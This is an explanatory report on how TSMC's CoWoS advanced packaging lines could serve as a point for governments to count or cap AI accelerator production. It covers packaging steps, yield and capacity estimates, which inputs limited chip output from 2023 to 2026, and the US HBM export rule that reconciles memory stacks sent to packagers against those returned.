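# Advanced packaging capacity, such as TSMC's CoWoS, as a place to monitor and limit AI chip production

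## How an AI chip is packaged, and what could be counted there

Advanced packaging joins several finished pieces of silicon into one component. Virtually all high-end AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, go through CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. CoWoS is a family of packaging processes from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TSMC had only ten advanced packaging facilities in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Packaging lines are therefore a candidate place for governments to count AI chips during production or limit how many are made.

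### The parts of a package

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Chipmakers print many copies of it on a wafer and then cut the wafer up. The printing tools can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at a time, which limits the size of the die. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 2*, calls this maximum area the reticle limit. The logic die in the H100, Nvidia's top AI chip in 2023, is 814 mm², so it could hardly be any larger. The later B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its cost.

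The processor also needs data quickly, and in AI work the link to memory often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) widens that link. It consists of memory dies stacked vertically, typically eight or twelve high, on a base die that controls them. Each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 for a standard DDR5 memory module, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). The wires also have to be short, because energy use rises with distance. HBM's wires run for millimetres, while the memory on a gaming card sits centimetres from the processor. Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package base can hold wires that dense.

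An interposer is a thin layer of fine wiring that lies beneath the logic dies and HBM stacks and connects them. Under the interposer is the substrate, a larger base with coarser wiring that carries power and signals between the package and the circuit board. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging because the dies sit side by side on shared wiring rather than directly on top of each other.

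### From blank wafer to tested package

Packaging begins with the interposer. According to *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), TSMC etches deep, narrow holes into a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper, forming columns that will later carry power and signals through the interposer. It then builds several layers of wiring over the columns and adds tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. Making an interposer takes much the same steps as ordinary chipmaking, even though the interposer has no transistors. That is a hurdle for independent packaging companies, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). *AI Expansion* reported in 2023 that two of the largest, ASE and Amkor, had to obtain their interposers from a chip manufacturer such as UMC.

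Logic dies and HBM stacks arrive at the packaging line already tested. A bonding machine places them on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that fixes them there. This bonding step is the important one for counting because it joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one object. Until then, their owner can store, ship or sell them separately.

TSMC then fills the gaps around the solder joints with resin, which protects them from stress. It moulds more resin over the dies, polishes the top flat and grinds the back of the wafer until the interposer is about 0.1 mm thick. The grinding exposes the buried ends of the copper columns. TSMC adds larger solder bumps to that side, cuts the wafer into units and mounts each unit on its substrate.

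The last step is to test the finished package. A failure here is expensive because the logic dies and HBM, which had already passed their own tests, cannot be recovered, as Epoch AI notes in its cost estimate for the B200.

### Three versions of CoWoS

The versions of CoWoS differ in what the interposer is made of. In CoWoS-S, it is a single piece of silicon. TSMC has produced CoWoS-S since 2012 and offers it with interposers up to 3.3 times the reticle limit, according to TSMC's *CoWoS®* page. To make an interposer larger than one reticle, the printing tool must join several exposures edge to edge, and a sheet of silicon 0.1 mm thick cracks more easily as it gets larger.

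CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with layers of copper and polymer. It costs less and flexes a little, but its wiring is less dense.

CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer, so the densest wiring is only where two dies connect. TSMC recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for anything larger than 3.3 reticles. The B200 was Nvidia's first product to use CoWoS-L. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 package, taken from a working server, that contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

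### Who does what, and when

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers fabricate logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package them roughly 8 weeks before. Its methodology uses 10 weeks for the logic because it counts from the wafer's completion. Between fabrication and packaging, a die spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting. The HBM must be available before packaging starts. CoWoS, final assembly and test then take about eight weeks, so nearly two months' output is in these stages at any moment.

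The wait before packaging can be much longer. In 2023 Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before anyone had the capacity to package them, and Patel and colleagues report that TSMC was to hold the wafers in a "die bank", a store for nearly finished silicon. A count at the packaging line would miss dies in such a store until they are packaged.

Nvidia contracts out every stage of production. The *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report lists TSMC and Samsung among the makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble and test the final products. For packaging, the step in between, the report mentions only CoWoS technology. TSMC does most of the CoWoS packaging, though a few outside packagers hold licences. One is SPIL, an ASE subsidiary, which has the right and the equipment to package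 chips with CoWoS-S, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

### From wafers to chips

Analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month, the number of interposer wafers a line can process. To convert that into chips, they multiply it by the number of packages that fit on each wafer and by the yield, the share of those packages that work.

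Good packages = interposer wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Epoch AI rearranges the same formula, dividing an estimated number of chips by the other two terms to find how many wafers those chips used.

Fewer packages fit on a wafer as packages get larger. A 300 mm wafer with an unusable rim of 3 mm has about 67,900 mm² of usable area. Epoch AI uses 11 by 11 mm as the standard footprint of an HBM stack. At that size, the H100's logic die and six memory positions cover 1,540 mm². The B200's two dies and eight stacks cover about 2,570 mm², or three reticles, excluding any gaps between them. An interposer of 3.3 reticles has an area of 2,831 mm². A regular grid centred on the wafer fits only 16 square interposers of that size, compared with almost 24 by area alone, because squares leave unused space at the edge of a circle.

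| Interposer size | Area | Side, if square | Packages per wafer | Good packages from 10,000 wafers at 98% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles (the limit for CoWoS-S) | 2,831 mm² | 53 mm | 16 | 156,800 |
| 5.5 reticles (in production in 2026) | 4,719 mm² | 69 mm | 9 | 88,200 |
| 14 reticles (due in 2028) | 12,012 mm² | 110 mm | 2 | 19,600 |

From the top row to the bottom, interposer area grows about fourfold but the number of packages per wafer falls eightfold, because large squares leave more of the wafer's round edge empty. Oblong interposers can do somewhat better (three of the largest area would fit if each measured 78 by 154 mm), and reducing this waste is one attraction of packaging on rectangular panels. Converting a capacity figure in wafers per month into a number of chips therefore requires knowing the package size.

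The number of packages also doesn't measure computing power. TSMC (2026) expects its 14-reticle package to hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. A wafer with two of these packages would carry about 20 compute dies, while the same wafer with 16 packages built like the B200 would carry 32. Moving to the larger package would therefore eliminate most of the packages on a wafer but well under half of the compute dies. A limit on the number of packages would become looser with each generation unless it also took account of what was inside them.

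Yield is harder to determine. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) model chip manufacturing emissions in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, and assume that each attachment to the interposer succeeds 99% of the time. Their baseline chip has 12 parts to attach (eight memory stacks and four logic stacks), so its assembly yield is 0.99 to the power of 12, or 88.6%. Doubling the parts to 24 lowers assembly yield to 78.6%. The 24-part chip also has a larger interposer, at about seven reticles. Larger interposers have more defects, so interposer yield falls from 64.9% to 43.5%.

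TSMC reports far higher yields. According to TrendForce, Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that 5.5-reticle packages were consistently yielding above 98%, and in some cases 99%. For a package of 12 parts, 98% would mean each attachment succeeds about 99.8% of the time. The 99% in the emissions model is a round assumption, so TSMC's figure is the better guide to its mature lines. New processes start with lower yields. Epoch AI used a range of 65% to 95% for the B200, whose version of CoWoS had early problems that a design change fixed by late 2024.

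A packaging line with a 98% yield scraps two packages in every hundred, while a line with an 80% yield scraps twenty, which gives an inspector ten times as many supposed failures to examine.

### What an observer could count

Metering here means counting what enters and leaves a packaging line so that others can check the figures. A cap is an agreed upper limit, which could apply to packaging capacity (wafers per month) or to packaged output (finished chips). Governments could meter a line without capping it, but if they capped it without metering, they would have to rely on the operator's word that it was staying under the limit.

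Five quantities lend themselves to counting. Suppose a line starts 100 interposer wafers, each with room for 16 packages built like the B200, and achieves a 98% yield:

| Quantity | In this example | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer wafers started | 100 | How many packages each wafer holds |
| Logic dies in | 3,200 | How powerful each die is |
| HBM stacks in | 12,800 | The capacity and speed of each stack |
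| Good packages out | 1,568 | How many dies and stacks are inside |
| Packages scrapped | 32, containing 64 dies and 256 stacks | Whether they really failed |

Each number is weak evidence alone, but the numbers can be checked against one another. The 1,568 good packages contain 3,136 logic dies and the scrap contains 64, which together account for the 3,200 that went in. Nuclear material accountants call this kind of comparison a material balance. If the operator had secretly packaged another hundred chips, it would have needed 200 more logic dies and 800 more memory stacks.

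An observer would need to know which product is being packaged, as well as the totals. The H100's interposer holds one logic die and six other pieces of silicon in the memory positions. In the 80 GB version, only five of those six are memory, so counting all six would overstate the memory by a fifth. The sixth can be a blank piece that gives the package structural support.

Governments that agreed to limit or monitor the growth of AI computing would need to know how many AI chips each side was making. Outsiders now infer this largely from company revenues and estimated prices. Packaging is a good place to look because so much of what passes through it is for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 (87% in its methodology) but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Inspectors at logic plants would have to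 pick AI dies out of a much larger flow of other chips. They would have much less sorting to do at a CoWoS line, although some networking chips and other processors go through the same machines.

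## TSMC's CoWoS lines from 2023 to 2026: how scarce they were and how well outsiders could tell

TSMC publishes no figure for its CoWoS capacity, so every figure in circulation is an outsider's estimate. On the company's October 2025 earnings call, management declined to give specific numbers for its 2026 plan when an analyst asked, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. The estimates agree that capacity rose steeply over the past three years but still left customers short. They are a much rougher guide to how many chips TSMC packaged.

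### Capacity year by year

Epoch AI took year-end figures for the years up to 2025 from SemiWiki, an industry website, and TrendForce, a market research firm. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays a forecast for 2026 from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cites an estimate for the end of 2026 and a reported plan for 2028 from TechNews, another Taiwanese outlet.

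Forecasts for 2027 differ more. In March 2026 the broker KGI raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 wafers per month to 170,000 (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). Four months later, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000.

| Date | Wafers per month | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
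| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce, compiled by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | The same |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | The same |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Economic Daily News, relayed by TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | TechNews, relayed by AsiaAI.FYI |
| End of 2027 | 170,000 | KGI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk reported by Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | TechNews, relayed by AsiaAI.FYI |

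Capacity grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, taking the middle of each range. It grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and slightly less than doubled in each of the next two years. The reported plan for 2028 would mean slower growth, about 41% a year. These figures cover TSMC's own lines. Economic Daily News expected outside packagers to add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month.

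At a symposium in May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year on average from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce, citing Reuters. Capacity in 2027 would then be at least about 19 times the 2022 level, but we can't calculate it without a figure for 2022. A 2027 capacity of 170,000 wafers per month would imply at most about 9,000 in 2022, and 200,000 would imply at most about 10,600. Both 2022 figures fit with 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023, so we can't use the growth rate to determine which forecast for 2027 is better.

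The close agreement between the two figures for 2026 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both come from the Taiwanese press and the reporters may well have spoken to the same brokers and equipment suppliers.

KGI's revision, for example, came from analysts' checks suggesting that TSMC would change its plans for the second phase of a packaging site called AP7. TSMC had intended the space for SoIC, a process that stacks dies directly on top of each other, but now seemed likely to give part of it to CoWoS. Someone watching the site could have seen the building go up without knowing what TSMC would make there.

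Equipment orders are a better clue because they are placed early. In July 2026, Chen put delivery times for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more, so an analyst who learned of an order could anticipate new capacity well before it opened. But at that point the toolmakers themselves were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get the orders.

### Who gets the capacity

Nvidia is TSMC's largest CoWoS customer, with more than half of the capacity. In September 2026, Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity to shrink in 2027 and AMD's use of it to grow, as reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

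A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer chips. KGI forecast in March that Nvidia and Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU accelerators, would each get 100,000 more wafers in 2027. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek was to get a smaller increase because the older CoWoS-S was in short supply and TSMC was putting most of its new capacity into CoWoS-L.

KGI based these allocations on what TSMC could supply, because demand far exceeded it. In a shortage like this, customer shares mostly reflect TSMC's decisions about whom to serve, and are a poor measure of how many chips each customer would buy if it could.

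Google's chips may appear under Broadcom in a list of TSMC's customers, while Epoch AI attributes them to Google. Anyone comparing TSMC's order book with declarations by AI chip owners would first have to match the two sets of names.

### How Epoch AI reconstructed 2025

Epoch AI calculated the combined share of supply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed for three inputs: CoWoS packaging, HBM, and logic wafers made on the 3 to 5 nm processes that AI accelerators used at the time. Each share is the four designers' consumption divided by total supply, and Epoch AI had to estimate both.

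For logic wafers, Epoch AI took the revenue TSMC reports for each manufacturing generation and divided it by estimated wafer prices. It then scaled the result up, because TSMC has only about 90% of the world's capacity at these generations. It measured HBM in dollars, using the memory maker Micron's market estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. For CoWoS, it assumed that monthly capacity changed at a steady rate between the year-end figures and added up the months.

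Epoch AI moved each supply window back to allow for production time. Logic dies for chips shipped in 2025 came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025, which Epoch AI counted as a third of 2024's production and two-thirds of 2025's. It moved the windows for HBM and packaging back by about eight weeks.

| Input | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
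|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 3.2–3.5 million | About 12% |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS wafers | 580,000–625,000 | Over 90% |

The delay has a large effect because capacity was growing so fast. The midpoints of the year-end ranges give about 645,000 CoWoS wafers for calendar 2025. Moving the window eight weeks earlier reduces that to about 586,000, a drop of about 7,000 wafers for each week of delay.

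To estimate consumption, Epoch AI started from chip sales. Companies report revenue for whole business segments, so Epoch AI calculated the number of chips sold from revenue, estimated average prices and an assumed mix of products. This method is least reliable when a company is selling two generations of chips at once.

Nvidia and AMD also hold inventory that has used up supply but doesn't yet appear in sales. Epoch AI estimated the amount from changes in the inventory on their balance sheets. It valued finished goods at the full cost of a chip. For unfinished goods, it assumed that half were bare logic dies and half already had their memory and packaging. Nobody outside the companies can check that split. Epoch AI also estimated AI chips' share of the inventory from their share of revenue.

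Epoch AI made no such adjustment for Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for their own use, so it probably slightly understates their consumption, particularly of HBM bought before packaging.

The last step, converting chips into inputs, also relied on many estimates, such as yields and die sizes. Epoch AI handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each estimate a range and a most likely value, drew a value for each at random, and calculated the shares. It repeated this many times and reported the median and a 90% interval of the results.

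The simulation drew each number independently, so some errors cancelled out, but real errors may not. If SemiWiki and TrendForce overstated capacity at the end of 2024, for example, they may well have overstated it at the end of 2025 too. The interval also does not account for an assumption that is wrong in every draw, such as a mistaken one about what the inventory contains.

Epoch AI infers from the three shares that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. The inference is stronger for packaging because that share is measured against capacity, so a figure above 90% means the lines were nearly full. The HBM share is measured against the value of the market, and AI designers would account for most of that market whether or not they wanted more. The low share of logic wafers suggests AI companies had room to use more, since they could have outbid makers of phones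 and PCs.

### Why packaging was the clearer signal in 2025

Suppose the four designers had doubled their output in 2025 while everyone else's stayed the same. Advanced logic production would have risen by about 12%, which an observer could easily mistake for the effect of strong phone sales. CoWoS output would have risen by about 90%, which hardly anything else could explain.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. A 10% rise in AI chip production would have needed about 40,000 more logic wafers, too few to detect when Epoch AI's range for total logic supply is 300,000 wafers wide. The rise would also have needed between 52,000 and 56,000 more CoWoS wafers. The range for CoWoS is 45,000 wafers wide, so outsiders could just about have detected the change from packaging data.

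TSMC's disclosures are poorly suited to tracking AI chip production. The company reports quarterly revenue for each generation of logic wafer, but AI chips were a small part of the total. It doesn't publish packaging volumes, which were nearly all for AI chips.

### How precise the estimates are

Epoch AI's range of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers spans only about 7.5% of the total. Assuming 15 packages per wafer and no yield losses, however, the 45,000-wafer difference amounts to 675,000 chips, enough for almost seven data centres with 100,000 accelerators each.

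The number of packages per wafer matters just as much. If the true average were 16 instead of 15, the same number of wafers would yield about 600,000 more chips. A one-percentage-point change in yield would add or remove about 90,000. The three-point gap between Epoch AI's two figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS (over 90% and 87%) amounts to 18,000 wafers, or 270,000 chips.

The wafer range itself may be too narrow. The same calculation gives about 546,000 wafers if every year-end figure is at the bottom of its range and about 627,000 if every one is at the top, a gap of 81,000 wafers, or 1.2 million chips. Errors all in the same direction are less likely than a mixture, but they are quite possible if the sources share informants.

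The uncertainty, measured in wafers, also grows as TSMC expands. If the 2026 range is a year-end figure, then combining it with the range for the end of 2025 gives a total of between 1.11 and 1.29 million wafers for calendar 2026. The percentage error is about the same as before, but the gap is now 180,000 wafers. That is 2.7 million chips at 15 packages per wafer, or 1.6 million if the packages are so large that only nine fit on a wafer.

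Estimates like these can show that capacity roughly doubled in a year, but they could not show whether a company had kept to an agreed limit on chips, because an excess of several hundred thousand chips would fall within the margin of error.

TSMC's financial reports do little to narrow outside estimates of its CoWoS capacity. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that 10% to 20% of the year's capital budget would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask making "and others". On a budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, that is $6 billion to $12.8 billion. When an analyst asked how much of it was for packaging, C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, replied that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, and that test equipment had become one.

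Outsiders could also try to estimate CoWoS volume by dividing TSMC's packaging revenue by a price per wafer. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the January 2026 earnings call. But that figure is approximate and includes processes other than CoWoS, and outsiders would have to guess the price.

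Supply-chain gossip fills some of the gap in public information, but TSMC can discourage it. The headline of *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports a gag order on the whole supply chain for CoPoS, the company's planned panel-based successor to CoWoS.

TSMC already has the information that outsiders are trying to reconstruct, and it has commercial reasons to keep it accurate. It knows what it packages, and it checks what customers tell it. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. So TSMC looks at the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. In October he said the company had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American sites, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account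 of that month's earnings call.

### What limits production in late 2026

The binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output at a given time. For AI chips:

Output = the smallest of (packages the logic dies can fill, packages the HBM can fill, packages the lines can process)

Suppose there are enough logic dies for 8 million packages, enough HBM for 9 million and enough packaging capacity for 10 million. Output is 8 million. Losing a tenth of the packaging capacity would not reduce output, but losing more than a fifth would.

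Packaging was probably the tightest limit on AI chip production, or close to it, from 2023 to 2025. Accounts of 2026 disagree about the main limit. In January, TSMC's management said its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reached the same conclusion in more detail, describing CoWoS as tight but easing and TSMC's 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

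They attribute this to all the main families of AI accelerators moving to 3 nm at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the processors and networking chips around them. TSMC had not built enough factory space. They expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to remain unable to fully meet demand for two years.

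Yet in July Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's rival packaging technology, and said he welcomed the competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reason makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but not the capacity to package them, so packaging still limited part of the market, even if wafers were the limit overall.

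Estimates of the two shortages also suggest that advanced wafers are scarcer than CoWoS capacity. Investors cited by TrendForce in June expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said his team assumed that demand for wafers at 3 nm and below was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was larger. Wei gave no number but said the gap was "very big". The analyst's assumption would leave 23% to 33% of wafer demand unmet, which is a larger shortage than for CoWoS if the CoWoS gap is also a share of demand.

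Chen reported in September that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all still short. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from late October, relays a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company may charge up to 20% more for CoWoS. TSMC would be unlikely to attempt such an increase if it had idle lines, but part of it could reflect costs, since Wei had said in July that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its tools.

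HBM is the other serious shortage. A given amount of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio is approaching four with the new HBM4 generation. Newer accelerators also need more HBM; Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips. The price of ordinary memory has risen so far that HBM is no longer clearly more profitable, so memory makers have less reason to switch capacity to it.

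KGI's March note shows HBM limiting one product, Nvidia's Rubin. HBM4 from SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, fell slightly short of Nvidia's latest standard, and redesigning the base die could delay shipments by about three months. In response, KGI cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's 2026 CoWoS allocation from over half to under half, but otherwise barely changed its customer forecasts for the year. A shortage of the newest memory can therefore change which chips go through a packaging line without much changing the number of wafers.

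The evidence suggests that wafers at 3 nm and below are the main limit on total output in late 2026, followed by HBM. Packaging still limits some customers and products.

This order will probably last through much of 2027. Under TSMC's October timetable, new 3 nm plants will start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, followed by another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. Until then, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. TrendForce expects the severe packaging shortage to begin easing by 2027. But packaging capacity is unlikely to grow far beyond the supply of 3 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans CoWoS with its 3 nm limits in mind, since packaging lines without wafers would waste money.

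### What changes when AI takes most 3 nm wafers

Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which covers everything from 3 to 5 nm and counts only accelerators, while the newer figures also include AI servers' main processors and networking chips. Still, the change is large. If AI used 86% of 3 nm output, doubling AI production would require 86% more 3 nm wafers, almost as strong a signal as packaging gave in 2025.

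Outsiders could also partly track TSMC's 3 nm output through its reported revenue. TSMC said that 3 nm brought in 30% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm revenue grew by about 28%. Two years ago, a new iPhone could have explained such a jump, but in 2027 AI will be the most likely explanation. Observers will still have to separate higher prices from higher volume.

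CoWoS output may become a slightly less reliable indicator of accelerator production. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS because of demand for processors to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. If those are general-purpose server processors, a larger share of CoWoS wafers will go to chips other than accelerators.

A shortage of wafers also makes packaging capacity a less reliable guide to chip production. Multiplying capacity by packages per wafer gives a fair estimate of output when the lines are full, but an overestimate when they are waiting for logic dies. Counts of what passes through the lines avoid this problem, but only TSMC has them.

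Spare capacity would also make concealment easier, because an operator could package extra dies without displacing customers' orders. On a full line, every secret package takes the place of one that a customer expects, and that customer will notice. Even with spare capacity, the operator would still need the dies and the HBM, so records of those inputs become more important as packaging capacity becomes less scarce.

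Wafer counts cannot simply replace packaging counts, because the same number of wafers can yield different numbers of chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, would yield roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Counting finished packages at the packaging line avoids this ambiguity, since each has a known design and amount of memory.

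Wafer output at 3 nm may not remain a useful indicator of AI chip production, either. Phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which is partly why AI's share of 3 nm is rising so fast, and AI chips will follow them. AMD's MI400 accelerator already uses 2 nm for its compute dies. Once phones and accelerators share a manufacturing generation again, AI chip production will be harder to estimate from wafer output, and observers will have to rely more on packaging.

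## The US rule that counts memory stacks into and out of packaging sites

Since December 2024, US export rules have required some companies to count the HBM stacks they send to a packaging site and compare the total with the stacks in the finished chips that come back. The requirement is part of License Exception HBM, one of a larger set of rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. It applies to only a small part of the world's HBM, but it legally requires a comparison that outside observers of TSMC cannot make.

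### What the December 2024 controls cover

Almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM stacks, according to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The Bureau (BIS) restricted HBM to slow China's production of those chips. BIS could do this without restricting processors because memory makers produce the stacks separately and packagers add them later, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make 97% of HBM wafers, according to the same paper.

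SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, but BIS claims authority over their memory under a rule that covers foreign goods made with certain US technology, software or tools.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send it elsewhere if they know that it is for a company headquartered in such a place. By default, BIS approves applications for sites in China that belong to foreign companies and refuses the rest. The controls took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates.

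BIS defines the controlled memory by its bandwidth density, which is the data it can transfer per second divided by its area. Memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that. If BIS had limited bandwidth alone, chip designers could have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

The control on the memory ends once a packager joins it to a processor. The rules for the finished chip then apply, and they depend mainly on how much computing the chip can do. A package with a weak processor may need no licence, whatever memory it contains. BIS lifts the memory control only if processing is the package's "dominant function", so a stack mounted only on its own controller die remains controlled.

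So the bonding step also changes the legal status of the memory.

### Which shipments qualify

A licence exception lets a company ship controlled goods without applying for a licence if it meets certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* gives the conditions for high-bandwidth memory, which cover every stage of its journey.

To qualify for the exception, the memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². For a stack with the standard 11 by 11 mm footprint, that means less than about 399 GB/s. The licence requirement starts at 242 GB/s for the same stack. Each stack in Nvidia's H100 delivers roughly 670 GB/s, so the exception covers only older or slower memory, because BIS considered anything faster too sensitive.

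The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or in a Country Group A:5 country, a group that includes South Korea and Japan. Its ultimate parent company can't be in China or another embargoed place. All three main HBM makers qualify.

The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it directly to the packaging site. The rule excludes distributors, and it excludes other intermediaries unless the packaging site has hired them to forward freight or clear customs. BIS wrote these conditions to prevent diversion, but they also make the count easier to trust, because fewer companies handle the stacks before they reach the packager.

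The packaging can't take place at a facility in China that also produces advanced chips. In the same rule, BIS also tells exporters to be suspicious when a facility is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, since production could run across both buildings.

Finally, the finished chip must stay below the US performance thresholds for advanced AI chips, so the count doesn't cover memory for the leading accelerators. The only exception is that packagers from the United States and listed countries may exceed the thresholds where a separate temporary licence allows it. The 2024 rule set that licence to expire on 31 December 2026.

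### A letter from some packagers, a count for the rest

How the exporter accounts for the memory depends on who owns the packaging site. If the packager has its headquarters in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6 (which includes Taiwan), and has no Chinese ultimate parent, it only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to their designer. This is true even if the site is in China. The confirmation goes to "the producer of the chips", which presumably means the memory maker.

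Any other packager, such as the Chinese company JCET, must return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent before shipping them to the buyer. A South Korean memory maker could send stacks to a packager in China, receive the finished chips in South Korea, and then ship them back to a customer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024) explains that the return trip lets the exporter confirm that nobody has diverted the memory, and that packagers exempt from this requirement pose a lower risk of diversion.

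Companies must keep both the letter and the count as export control records and give them to BIS on request, but neither goes to BIS automatically. The same notice created a code, C71, that companies enter in US export filings when they use the exception. Customs data can show how often exporters use the exception for shipments from the United States, but not for memory that goes straight from South Korea to China.

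The rule doesn't specify how to count memory stacks inside a sealed package. The easiest way is to multiply the number of chips by the number of stacks in the design. But some memory positions may not hold memory, as in the 80 GB H100, so a careful exporter would also test at least a sample of the chips.

### The 1% trigger

Suppose a memory maker sends 100,000 stacks to a Chinese-owned packager for a chip that uses four stacks. If every package works, 25,000 chips come back and the numbers match. Otherwise the exporter has to work out the discrepancy. The rule gives no formula, but the natural reading is:

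Discrepancy = (stacks sent − stacks in the finished chips returned) ÷ stacks sent

| What happens at the packaging site | Stacks returned in finished chips | Discrepancy | Above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every package works | 100,000 | 0% | No |
| 99.5% of packages work | 99,500 | 0.5% | No |
| Every package works, but 1,000 stacks go missing | 99,000 | 1% | No |
| 98% of packages work | 98,000 | 2% | Yes |
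| 80% of packages work | 80,000 | 20% | Yes |

A discrepancy above 1% is a red flag, export lawyers' term for a sign that goods may be going somewhere they shouldn't. Until the exporter resolves it, the exporter can't send the finished chips to their designer or any more of this memory to that designer or that packager.

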